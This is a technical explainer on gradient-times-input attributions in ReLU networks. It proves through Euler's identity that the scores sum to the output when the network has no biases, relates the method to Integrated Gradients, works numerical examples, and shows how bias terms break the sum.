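# Gradient-times-input attributions and Euler's identity in ReLU networks with and without biases

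## Gradients, attributions and the requirement that they sum to the output

Gradient-times-input is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It scores each input feature, such as a pixel or an entry in a medical record, by multiplying the feature's value by the derivative of the output with respect to that feature. Together, the scores form an attribution, which is an account of how much each feature contributed to the output.

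Gradient-times-input scores sum exactly to the network's output if ReLU is the only nonlinearity and no layer adds a constant (a bias). This follows from Euler's identity for homogeneous functions. Trained networks usually have biases or other components that break the identity, and then the sum generally differs from the output.

### Layers, biases and gradients

A neuron, the basic unit of a network, is defined in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) as multiplying each of its inputs by a weight, adding the products and a constant called the bias, and applying an activation function to the total. A layer is a set of neurons that share the same inputs. It computes Wx + b, where x is the vector of inputs, the matrix W holds the weights and the vector b holds the biases, and then applies the activation function to each entry. A feedforward network chains several layers,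 each taking the previous layer's output as its input, with no activation function after the last. Training sets the weights and biases.

The map from x to Wx + b is affine, and it is strictly linear only when b is zero. Most of what follows depends on this difference. "Bias" here means only the added constant b.

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is the activation function max(z, 0). Its derivative is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z, and does not exist at z = 0, where the graph has a corner.

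A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, the logit. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Attribution methods usually explain the logit, for two reasons. First, a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) pointed out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. The second reason is saturation, which Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) illustrate in *Not Just A Black Box* with the sum of two features passed through a sigmoid, a curve that flattens out at 0 and 1. If only the first feature is at 100, it gets credit for the whole rise from 0.5 to 1. If both are at 100, each gets half that credit, although the first feature has not changed. Scoring the sum before the sigmoid gives the first feature 100 in both cases. In what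 follows, f(x) is therefore a single real number, normally a logit.

The gradient of f at x is the vector of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ. Each one measures how fast the output changes when feature i changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, also used in training, computes all of them in one backward pass, which is a large part of the appeal of gradient-based attribution.

### Weight times value in a linear model

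Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the idea with two investments. An investor puts x₁ dollars into one and x₂ into the other, and the capital after ten years is

C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂.

The gradient is (1.05, 10) whatever the amounts invested. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar needs only these two numbers and should choose the second investment. Suppose the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The final capital is $115,000, of which $105,000 came from the first investment and $10,000 from the second (the paper misprints this last figure as $1,000), so the first contributed more even though its gradient is smaller. Ancona and colleagues call the weights, 1.05 and 10, a local attribution and the products of weight and amount a global one.

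The products are a natural score because they are the terms of the sum. Setting a feature to zero lowers the output by exactly that feature's product, whatever the other feature's value.

Suppose a relative has also promised the investor $5,000 at the end of the ten years, whatever happens. This adds an intercept, so C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ + 5,000. The gradient and the products don't change, so the products still sum to $115,000, but the capital is now $120,000. The investor would receive the other $5,000 even if both investments were zero, so there is no reason to attribute it to either feature.

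One option is to give the intercept its own entry. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* treats the bias as a neuron that is always on and gives it the score b. Another option is to divide the intercept among the features. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) shows an equal split, which would credit each investment with $2,500. The split restores the sum, but it depends on how the features are counted. If the investor had held the second investment in two accounts of $500, that investment would be credited with two thirds of the gift instead of half.

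### From the gradient to gradient-times-input

Simonyan and colleagues started from the same linear model but took the size of a pixel's weight as its importance. For a deep network, they replaced the weights with the gradient at the given image, which amounts to approximating the network by a first-order Taylor expansion there. They kept only the gradient's absolute value and, for colour images, the largest value across the three colour channels. The resulting saliency map marks the pixels that need to change least to move the class score most. The gradient is not multiplied by the pixel's value, and the map has no sign, so evidence for a class looks the same as evidence against it.

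Gradient-times-input was first described as such in a 2016 paper by Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, who used it as a comparison for their main subject, DeepLIFT. They observed that multiplying the gradient by the input substantially improved saliency maps, and they interpreted the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. Ancona and colleagues agree that the maps look sharper but say it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the image itself.

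Gradient maps and gradient-times-input maps can differ considerably. A feature with value zero always gets a gradient-times-input score of zero, however steep the gradient. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, compared the methods on handwritten digits with a little noise added. On a 4, the plain gradient marked the gap at the top, where an extra stroke would make it a 9, while gradient-times-input put almost all of its score on the existing strokes.

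Gradient times input also turned out to be a simpler form of an existing method, layer-wise relevance propagation, introduced by Bach and colleagues. That method distributes the output back through the network layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to what each added to the neuron's total. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that in consecutive steps, the total in the denominator of one cancels the activation in the numerator of the next. This leaves the input's value times a product of weights along active paths, which is the gradient times the input. The argument requires piecewise linear activations, and each neuron's total must include its bias. Kindermans and colleagues proved the same equivalence for networks of ReLUs and max-pooling (a layer that keeps the largest of several values), with each bias written as the weight on an extra input fixed at 1.

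Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) had earlier used nearly the same quantity for text in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*. They scored each word by the dot product of its embedding, the vector that represents the word inside the network, with the gradient at that vector. Their gradient was that of a training loss, not of a logit, and they took the absolute value of the product. They derived the score as the derivative with respect to an indicator that equals 1 when the word is present, and multiplying that derivative by 1 doesn't change it. The same number is therefore a plain gradient if the indicator counts as the input and a gradient-times-input score if the embedding does.

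### Completeness and the baseline

An attribution is complete if its scores add up to the output. The property comes in two versions, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, put side by side. Writing aᵢ for the score of feature i, they are

Σ aᵢ = f(x)  and  Σ aᵢ = f(x) − f(x′).

Here x′ is the baseline, a reference input, and the attributions measure change relative to it. Other papers call this property conservation, summation-to-delta or, in game theory, efficiency.

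The two versions agree only when the output at the baseline is zero. With the relative's gift included, the investor's two products fail the first version, because they sum to $115,000 and the output is $120,000. They satisfy the second version with a baseline of no investment, because the gift is included in both outputs and cancels in the subtraction. A claim that an attribution "sums to the output" is therefore incomplete unless the writer specifies the version.

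The user chooses the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common choices: all zeros, the average input, a sample from the training data, or a blurred copy of the image. The later DeepLIFT paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), uses all zeros for handwritten digits because zero is the background there. For DNA sequences, it uses the expected background frequencies of the four letters, or averages over shuffled copies of the sequence. It also notes that gradient-times-input implicitly uses a baseline of all zeros. If the average image was subtracted from a network's training images, as in the experiments of Simonyan and colleagues, an input of zeros represents the average image rather than a black image.

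Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call completeness a sanity check that the accounting is reasonably comprehensive. They think it matters most when somebody uses the output's numeric value, as when a model sets insurance premiums from a person's credit record. A customer who pays $900 and receives an explanation that adds up to $600 can fairly ask what accounts for the other $300. They trace the mathematics to the economics of cost-sharing, where several parties use a joint project and their shares must add up to its cost.

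Completeness also limits which attributions are admissible. A network with a thousand features has one output to explain and a thousand unknown scores, so without further conditions almost any set of scores is admissible. Completeness also rules out a failure that occurs in the one-feature network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which Sundararajan and colleagues consider with baseline 0 and input 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient-times-input gives the only feature a score of 0, but a complete attribution must give it 1 because that feature is responsible for the whole change.

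Gradient-times-input can also exceed the output. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single ReLU with a bias of −10 and an input of 10 + ε, just above the threshold. The output is ε, but the score is 10 + ε.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a method that repairs both cases. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has travelled:

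IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the flat example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, as it should be. For the ReLU with the bias of −10, the gradient is 0 until the threshold and 1 over the remaining length ε. The average gradient is ε/(10 + ε) and the distance is 10 + ε, so the score is ε.

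The method is complete by construction. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output along the line from x′ to x, so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). By the chain rule, g′(α) is the sum over features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′). Integrating this sum from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the same integral equals g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′).

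Sundararajan and colleagues assume that f is differentiable almost everywhere, but this doesn't rule out a path that lies entirely along a ReLU's corner, because a line has no volume in a space of many dimensions. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) addresses this gap with a version of the theorem that applies to deep networks. Software assigns ReLU some slope c at zero, usually 0, and the sum is the same for any c, because if a ReLU's input stays at zero along a stretch of the path, its rate of change there is zero, and c times zero adds nothing. A more common source of error is that computers approximate the integral with a finite number of steps, which makes the computed sum approximate too. Sundararajan and colleagues put the number of gradient evaluations needed at between 20 and 300.

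Gradient-times-input is integrated gradients with a zero baseline and with the gradient at the input x in place of the average gradient along the path. The two methods agree whenever the gradient is constant along the line from zero to x, as it is in a ReLU network without biases.

### Exact sums and correct scores

"Exact" here means only that the scores sum to the output, which is a weak condition on any single score. For example, f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ has an output of 1 at the point (1, 1), and the gradient-times-input scores are 3 and −2. Bach and colleagues describe, but reject, a rule that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term, which here gives 0.6 and 0.4. Both pairs of scores sum to 1, but the second gives x₂ a positive score even though x₂ lowers the output.

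It is harder to choose between attributions for the function min(x₁, x₂), which a small ReLU network without biases can compute exactly as x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁). At the input (1, 3) the output is 1. Gradient-times-input assigns all of it to x₁, and so does Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages each feature's contribution over the orders in which the features could be switched on, gives each feature ½. All three attributions sum to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the preference between these answers somewhat subjective. Shrikumar and colleagues got the same all-or-nothing result from an early DeepLIFT rule. They thought it misleading, since both inputs matter to a minimum, and designed a new rule to avoid it.

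We can determine, by proof or by measurement, which networks have gradient-times-input scores that sum to f(x), and how large the gap is for the rest. Whether the individual scores are the right ones is a separate question, and an exact sum is not enough to answer it.

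## The proof that gradient times input sums to the output without biases

The proof that the scores sum to the output of a ReLU network without biases is a few lines long. It relies on the fact that multiplying every input feature by the same positive number multiplies the output by that number.

### Euler's identity

A function f is positively homogeneous of degree k if f(ax) = aᵏf(x) for every input x and every a greater than 0. For example, doubling both sides of a rectangle doubles its perimeter and quadruples its area, so as functions of the two sides, the perimeter has degree one and the area has degree two. The restriction to positive a matters for neural networks because ReLU satisfies ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z) when a is positive, but not when a is negative. For instance, ReLU(−3 × 2) is 0, while −3 × ReLU(2) is −6.

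Euler's identity holds for any such function at any point x where it is differentiable:

Σ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ = k f(x).

We can prove the identity by differentiating both sides of f(ax) = aᵏf(x) with respect to a while holding x fixed. By the chain rule, the derivative of the left side is the sum over features of xᵢ times ∂f/∂xᵢ evaluated at ax. The derivative of the right side is kaᵏ⁻¹f(x). Setting a = 1 gives the identity.

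The left side is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores, and when k = 1 the right side is the output. A rectangle with sides 3 and 2 shows the effect of the degree. Its perimeter is 10, the gradient of the perimeter is (2, 2), and the scores 6 and 4 add up to 10. Its area is 6, the gradient of the area is (2, 3), and the scores 6 and 6 add up to 12, twice the area.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) states the result for ReLU networks without biases and proves it with a small step instead of a derivative. If the input is scaled by 1 + ε for a tiny ε, homogeneity implies that the output changes by εf(x). A first-order Taylor expansion gives the same change as ε times the gradient dotted with x, so f(x) equals the gradient dotted with x.

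Both versions of the argument show that the sum of the scores is the rate at which the output changes as the whole input is scaled by a, measured at a = 1. This holds for any differentiable function, homogeneous or not. The sum equals the output when the output is proportional to a.

The identity also has a converse. Suppose the scores sum to k times the output at every point along a ray from the origin, and let g(a) = f(ax). Then a·g′(a) = k·g(a), and the only solutions are constant multiples of aᵏ. A smooth function whose scores sum to the output everywhere must therefore have degree one. The same holds for ReLU networks, where g consists of straight pieces. With k = 1, each piece must be a multiple of a, and the multiple is the same on every piece because g has no jumps.

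Homogeneity of degree one is weaker than linearity. The length of a vector, √(x₁² + x₂²), is homogeneous of degree one but is linear only along rays from the origin. At (3, 4) the length is 5 and the gradient is (0.6, 0.8), so the gradient-times-input scores are 1.8 and 3.2, which add up to 5.

Gowda, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Gradients of Homogeneous Functions*, use the identity to recover a function from its gradient. They design a network that outputs the gradient of a homogeneous function of degree k, then take the dot product with the input x and divide by k. In one application, the function is the largest inner product between a query x and the vectors in a database. It has degree one, and its gradient is the best-matching vector (if there is no tie), so the dot product of the gradient with x equals the largest inner product. In another, the function measures how much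 of a signal's energy the best of several subspaces captures. It has degree two, so the dot product is twice the captured energy.

### Layers that keep degree one

A network composes its layers, so it is homogeneous of degree one if every layer is. If layers g and h satisfy g(ax) = a·g(x) and h(az) = a·h(z), then h(g(ax)) = h(a·g(x)) = a·h(g(x)). The rest of the proof checks each layer separately. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) does this for most of the layers in common image classifiers.

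Multiplication by a weight matrix has degree one because W(ax) = aWx. A convolution slides a small set of weights across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. This is also multiplication by a matrix, one that repeats those weights and is zero elsewhere. Convolutions often pad the image's border with zeros, which keeps the degree at one because zero times a is zero. Padding with any other constant would act as a bias.

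ReLU has degree one because multiplying by a positive a cannot change a number's sign. A positive total z becomes az and passes through, while a negative total stays negative and still gives 0. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative totals by a small slope such as 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, has degree one for the same reason. Hesse and colleagues prove this for every activation function made of two straight lines through the origin, one for positive and one for negative totals. Any corner has to be at zero. ReLU6, a version of ReLU used in some networks for mobile phones, caps its output at 6, which adds a second corner. It maps 4 to 4 but 8 to 6, so it does not have degree one, even though it is piecewise linear and adds no constant.

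Pooling layers shrink an image by summarising each small patch with one number. Average pooling is another matrix product. Max pooling keeps the largest value in the patch. Multiplying every value by a > 0 preserves their order, so the same entry remains the largest and the output is also multiplied by a. Min pooling works the same way.

A skip connection adds a layer's input x to the output g(x) of a later layer. If g has degree one, scaling x by a scales both terms by a, so the sum also has degree one. Hesse and colleagues write the skip connection as a matrix product by appending an identity matrix to the weights, which keeps an unchanged copy of the input. Concatenating the outputs of several layers, as DenseNets do, also preserves degree one.

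A network that consists only of these layers therefore has degree one, and its gradient-times-input scores sum to its output wherever it is differentiable. Hesse and colleagues list AlexNet, VGG and a version of ResNet without normalisation layers among the well-known image classifiers that meet the conditions once their biases are removed. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) describes a newer example, a network with 0.82 million parameters that removes noise from colour photographs and is built from modern convolutional blocks. It uses leaky ReLU, adds no constant in any layer, and has a form of batch normalisation that rescales by the variance without subtracting a mean. Its designers chose this combination so that the trained network would have degree one.

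A ReLU network without biases outputs zero when its input is zero, since f(ax) = a·f(x) goes to zero as a does. The two versions of completeness from the previous section are therefore the same when the baseline is all zeros.

### The network as a product of matrices

A second proof looks inside the network. ReLU either keeps a neuron's total or replaces it with zero, which amounts to multiplying it by 1 or 0. For a whole layer, these factors form a diagonal matrix D, the mask, with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. A network with three layers and no biases is then

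f(x) = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x,

where W₃ has a single row because the output is a single number.

The function f(x) = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x is not linear in x overall, because the masks D₁ and D₂ depend on x. The masks change only when some neuron's total crosses zero, so if no total is exactly zero at x, a small enough change in x leaves every mask the same. Inputs that share the same masks form a linear region, and inside it f(x) = v·x, where v is the fixed row W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁. The gradient of v·x is v, so the gradient dotted with x is f(x).

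The same proof covers the other layers in the list. For leaky ReLU, the mask has the small slope in place of 0. Max pooling becomes a matrix with a single 1 in each row, at the position of the largest entry. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives the general form of this representation, in which a deep ReLU network is an affine function on each region and the constant term is zero if the network has no biases.

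The first proof applies to any function of degree one, including the curved length function. The second requires a piecewise linear network, but it also breaks each score down into paths through the network. Multiplying out the matrices turns vᵢ into a sum over all paths from feature i to the output that pass only through active neurons, where each path contributes the product of its weights. Feature i's score is that sum times xᵢ.

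Researchers have used this representation itself to explain image denoising networks. *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019) studies networks that take a noisy image y and return a clean one. Because the output is a whole image, the product of weights and masks is a full matrix, A_y, and the clean image is A_y times y. Each row of A_y holds the weights the network applies to the noisy pixels to estimate one clean pixel, and the paper displays such rows for several architectures. Multiplying a row entry by entry with the noisy image gives the gradient-times-input scores for that clean pixel, which sum to its value.

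The representation also gives a way to compute the scores without derivatives. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) describes running the network once, freezing the masks, and then sending in one feature at a time with all the others set to zero. Without biases, each of these later runs returns one feature's score. The paper compared its matrix of scores with the result of automatic differentiation, the software routine that carries out backpropagation. The largest difference was 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁷, or about 10⁻¹⁵ in relative terms, which is rounding error.

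In practice, the network must be in evaluation mode. Dropout, a training technique, switches off a random set of neurons in each pass. If it is still on, the pass that gives the output and the pass that gives the gradient can switch off different neurons, so the sum need not match the output.

### A worked example

An example network has two input features, three hidden ReLU neurons and one output. The hidden neurons have weights (1, −1), (1, 2) and (−1, 1), the output weights are (3, 1, 4), and the input is x = (2, 1).

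| Hidden neuron | Weights | Total at (2, 1) | After ReLU | Output weight | Adds to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The output is 3 + 4 + 0 = 7. Neuron 3 is inactive, so the gradient comes from the first two neurons only:

3 × (1, −1) + 1 × (1, 2) = (4, −1).

Multiplying by the input gives scores of 8 for the first feature and −1 for the second, and 8 − 1 = 7.

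Each of these scores is the sum of the contributions along the feature's paths to the output. The first feature contributes 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 through neuron 1 and 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 through neuron 2. The second feature contributes 1 × (−1) × 3 = −3 through neuron 1 and 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 through neuron 2. These two contributions mostly cancel, so its score is only −1.

Multiplying the input by 10 gives (20, 10). The totals become 10, 40 and −10, the same two neurons are active, and the output is 70. The gradient is still (4, −1) and the scores are 80 and −10. In a network without biases, a linear region contains the whole ray from the origin through each of its points, except the origin itself. Here the region around x is the wedge of inputs with x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂ > 0, with its tip at the origin.

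The example also helps to distinguish homogeneity in the input from homogeneity in the weights. In the literature on how networks train, "homogeneous" usually refers to the weights. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, call a network L-homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by c multiplies the output by cᴸ, with the input held fixed. A bias-free ReLU network with L layers has degree L in the weights, but degree one in the input at any depth. Euler's identity applies to the weights as well. In the example, the output weights times their derivatives sum to 3 × 1 + 1 × 4 + 4 × 0 = 7, and the hidden weights times theirs also sum to 7. The total is 14, which is twice the output because the network has two layers. This sum divides the output among the weights and does not directly attribute it to the input features.

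### Inputs where ReLU has no derivative

Both proofs assume that the network is differentiable at x, but it may not be if a neuron's total is exactly zero. This would usually be a coincidence in a network with biases, but it can be common in one without them. For example, if the background of an image has the value zero, as in the usual datasets of handwritten digits, every first-layer convolutional neuron whose patch lies entirely in the background has a total of exactly zero.

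Automatic differentiation still returns a gradient at such points, using the slope c that the software assigns to ReLU at zero. The scores sum to the output whatever the value of c. At each neuron whose total is zero, the mask entry is c, and c times zero is zero, which is also what ReLU returns. The product W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x therefore still equals f(x). Backpropagation computes the row W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ with these same masks, so the row dotted with x is f(x). The argument holds even if c differs between neurons. For max pooling with a tie, it holds if the software picks one of the tied entries or divides a total weight of 1 among them.

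The individual scores do depend on c. At the input (1, 1) in the worked example, neurons 1 and 3 have totals of zero, neuron 2 has a total of 3, and the output is 3. The software returns the gradient (1 − c, 2 + c), so the scores are 1 and 2 when c = 0, and 0 and 3 when c = 1. As the input approaches (1, 1) from the side where x₁ is larger, the scores approach 4 and −1. From the other side, they approach −3 and 6. All four pairs sum to 3, but the first feature's score ranges from −3 to 4.

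Euler's identity has a version that covers such points without reference to software. It uses the Clarke generalised gradient of f at x, which is the set of all limits of ordinary gradients at differentiable points approaching x, together with all weighted averages of those limits. At (1, 1) in the example, this set consists of all weighted averages of (4, −1) and (−3, 6). *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (2020) proves that if f is positively homogeneous of degree L and locally Lipschitz (its slopes are bounded near each point), then every vector in this set, dotted with x, gives L·f(x). The proof starts from the ordinary identity at the differentiable points. The identity still holds in the limit, and an average of vectors that all give L·f(x) gives L·f(x) too. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) has a similar theorem for convex functions,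 and notes that the result doesn't depend on which possible gradient is chosen.

This theorem does not fully cover what software does, because automatic differentiation can return a vector outside the Clarke set. The function ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) equals x₁ − x₂ everywhere, so its gradient is always (1, −1), the only vector in the set. At (1, 1) both ReLUs receive zero, and software that uses c = 0 returns (0, 0). The correct scores are 1 and −1 and the computed ones are 0 and 0, but both pairs sum to the output, 0, so a check on the sum cannot detect the wrong gradient here. The argument from the masks explains this case, but the generalised gradient does not.

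### Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline

Homogeneity fixes not only the sum of the scores but also their relation to Integrated Gradients, the method that averages the gradient along the line from a baseline to the input. Hesse and colleagues prove that if f is positively homogeneous of degree k, with k at least 1, and the baseline is all zeros, then

IGᵢ(x) = (1/k) · xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ.

The first step is to find how the gradient changes along the line. Differentiating f(αx) = αᵏf(x) with respect to xᵢ gives α times the partial derivative at αx on the left, and αᵏ times the partial derivative at x on the right. Dividing by α shows that the gradient at αx is αᵏ⁻¹ times the gradient at x. The average gradient in Integrated Gradients is therefore the gradient at x times the integral of αᵏ⁻¹ from 0 to 1, which is 1/k. Multiplying by xᵢ, the distance from the baseline, gives the formula. A ReLU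 network usually has no gradient at the origin, where its linear regions meet, so Hesse and colleagues start the integral at a small positive number and take the limit as it goes to zero.

For the area of a rectangle with sides 3 and 2, gradient-times-input assigns 6 to each side, which sums to 12, twice the area. Integrated Gradients assigns 3 to each side, which sums to the area. Neural networks also contain such products, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) halves the gradient in certain layers of degree two to stop the scores from doubling.

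For degree one, the factor 1/k disappears and the two methods give the same scores, feature by feature. Ancona and colleagues had already noted this for linear models, and the proposition extends it to nonlinear networks of degree one. The scores can then be computed faster, with one backward pass instead of the repeated gradient evaluations that the integral requires. In Hesse and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, the two methods agreed almost perfectly on bias-free networks.

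The proposition also means that gradient-times-input inherits the other guarantees of Integrated Gradients. For example, if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. Gradient-times-input failed this test on 1 − ReLU(1 − x) in the previous section, but that function needs biases. In a bias-free network with a zero baseline, when only one feature is nonzero, its score equals the whole output. Hesse and colleagues also propose that multiplying the input and the baseline by the same positive number should multiply every score by that number, because they argue that being able to predict a model's behaviour is part of understanding it. Gradient-times-input meets this requirement on bias-free networks because the gradient is constant along each ray from the origin.

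These results depend on the zero baseline. Suppose the baseline in the worked example is (0, 1) instead. The output there is 6, so the change to explain is 7 − 6 = 1. Only the first feature differs, by 2, and Integrated Gradients gives it a score of 1, whereas multiplying the gradient at x by the difference gives 4 × 2 = 8. The scores differ because the output first falls from 6 to 3 along the line from (0, 1) to (2, 1) and then rises to 7, and the gradient at x reflects only the rise. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed baseline is a limitation, since it generally favours features with large values and other baselines may suit some tasks better.

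### Logits and probabilities

In a classifier, the network is homogeneous of degree one up to the logits. The softmax that follows is not, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and so cannot all double when the logits do. Hesse and colleagues therefore treat the softmax as part of the training loss and take f to be the logit of one class.

The sum of the scores for a probability has an exact formula. Let z_c be the logit of class c and p_c its probability. The derivative of p_c with respect to its own logit is p_c(1 − p_c), and with respect to another logit z_j it is −p_c p_j. By the chain rule, the gradient of p_c with respect to the input is

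∇p_c = p_c (∇z_c − Σ p_j ∇z_j),

where the sum runs over all classes. Now take the dot product with x. Each logit has degree one, so Euler's identity replaces every x·∇z_j with z_j:

x·∇p_c = p_c (z_c − Σ p_j z_j).

The scores sum to the class's probability times the amount by which its logit exceeds the probability-weighted mean logit. They sum to the probability only if that amount is 1.

Adding a second class with output weights (1, 1, 0) to the worked example shows the size of the discrepancy. At x = (2, 1), the first class has a logit of 7 and the second has a logit of 5, so the first class's probability is 0.88. The probability-weighted mean logit is 6.76. The scores for the first class's probability are 0.42 and −0.21, which sum to 0.88 × (7 − 6.76) = 0.21. If the input is three times as large, the logits are 21 and 15, the probability rises to 0.998, and the scores sum to only 0.015.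 The sum measures how fast the probability changes as the input scales up, so it is small here because a probability close to 1 can barely increase, which is the saturation problem from the previous section.

The sum can also be too large. If one of 1,000 classes has a logit of 5 and the rest have logits of 0, that class has a probability of 0.13, but its scores sum to 0.56. The sum is negative for a class whose logit is below the mean, although a probability is never negative. The sums for all classes always add up to zero, because the probabilities add up to 1 at every scale.

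Taking the logarithm doesn't restore completeness. The scores for log p_c sum to z_c − Σ p_j z_j, which equals log p_c plus the entropy of the predicted probabilities, −Σ p_j log p_j. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, so the gap between the sum and log p_c is small only when one class has nearly all the probability. In the two-class example, log p_c is −0.13, the entropy is 0.37 and the scores sum to 0.24. The gap matters for methods that differentiate a training loss, such as that of Denil and colleagues, because the usual loss for a classifier is −log p_c.

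The difference between two logits, by contrast, has degree one. In the example, the difference is 7 − 5 = 2. Its gradient is (4, −1) − (2, 1) = (2, −2), and the scores 4 and −2 sum to 2. For two classes, this difference is the log-odds, so it suits a user who wants scores that sum exactly and still relate to the probabilities. It also removes an ambiguity in single logits. Adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but generally changes each logit's scores, while the added function cancels in the difference.

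## What bias terms do to the sum

Most trained ReLU networks have biases, so the proof in the previous section does not apply to them directly. If we count the biases as inputs, the proof applies and gives an exact formula for the part of the output that gradient-times-input leaves out.

### The full-gradient decomposition

If we multiply x by a positive number a, a layer's total changes from Wx + b to aWx + b, which is generally not a multiple of the old total. If we multiply b by a too, the total becomes a(Wx + b). ReLU passes the factor on, so the next layer receives a times its old input, and the same argument applies there. Writing b for the biases of all layers together, we get

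f(ax; ab) = a·f(x; b).

A ReLU network with biases is therefore positively homogeneous of degree one in the input and all the biases jointly. Euler's identity for this longer list of variables is

f(x) = Σ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ bⱼ ∂f/∂bⱼ.

This is the full-gradient decomposition of Srinivas and Fleuret. The first sum is the total of the gradient-times-input scores. The second is the total of the bias scores, where each bias's score is its value times the derivative of the output with respect to it. This second total, called the bias share or the Euler residual, equals f(x) minus the dot product of the gradient and x. The individual bias scores require the derivative for each bias, which the usual backward pass already computes for training.

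The bias share can be negative. In the first section's example of a ReLU with a bias of −10, the feature's score exceeds the output by 10, and adding the bias score of −10 gives the output. Srinivas and Fleuret also count implicit constants in normalisation layers as biases.

Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer (2021), in *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation*, derive the same formula layer by layer. For three layers, with the masks D₁ and D₂ from the previous section, it reads

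f(x) = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x + W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃.

Each bias passes only through the layers above it, and the row that multiplies it is the derivative of the output with respect to that bias. The output bias b₃ always contributes its full value. A hidden bias contributes only along paths of active neurons, so the bias of an inactive neuron has a score of zero.

*Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) points out that the decomposition can also start at a hidden layer. The output equals the sum of that layer's activations, each multiplied by the output's derivative with respect to it, plus the scores of all biases in later layers. The activation scores therefore have the same sum at every layer unless the network has biases, which make the sum change from one layer to the next.

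### The worked example with biases

Suppose the three hidden neurons in the previous section's example have biases −0.5, 1 and 3, and the output has a bias of 1. The weights and the input x = (2, 1) stay the same. All three neurons are now active. The table splits each neuron's contribution to the output into parts from the two features and its own bias.

| Hidden neuron | Total at (2, 1) | Output weight | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | From bias | Adds to output |
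|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 3 | 6 | −3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | −2 + 1 + 3 = 2 | 4 | −8 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Output bias | | | | | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 0 | 3 | 12.5 | 15.5 |

The output is 15.5, the gradient is (0, 3), and the gradient-times-input scores are 0 and 3. The biases account for the other 12.5.

The scores don't satisfy the baseline version of completeness either. At an input of zero, the neurons' totals are −0.5, 1 and 3, and the output is 0 + 1 + 12 + 1 = 14. The output therefore changes by 15.5 − 14 = 1.5, but the scores sum to 3.

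Integrated Gradients scores from a zero baseline do sum to 1.5. On the first half of the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), neuron 1 is inactive and the gradient is (−3, 6). On the second half, it is active and the gradient is (0, 3). The average gradient is (−1.5, 4.5), so the scores are −3 and 4.5. The two methods agreed on every feature in the bias-free network, but here gradient-times-input gives the first feature a score of 0, while Integrated Gradients gives it −3.

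### Two separate effects

Without biases, this network had an output of 7 and feature scores of 8 and −1. Biases change these numbers by adding their own terms to the sum and by changing which neurons are active, which changes the gradient and so the feature scores.

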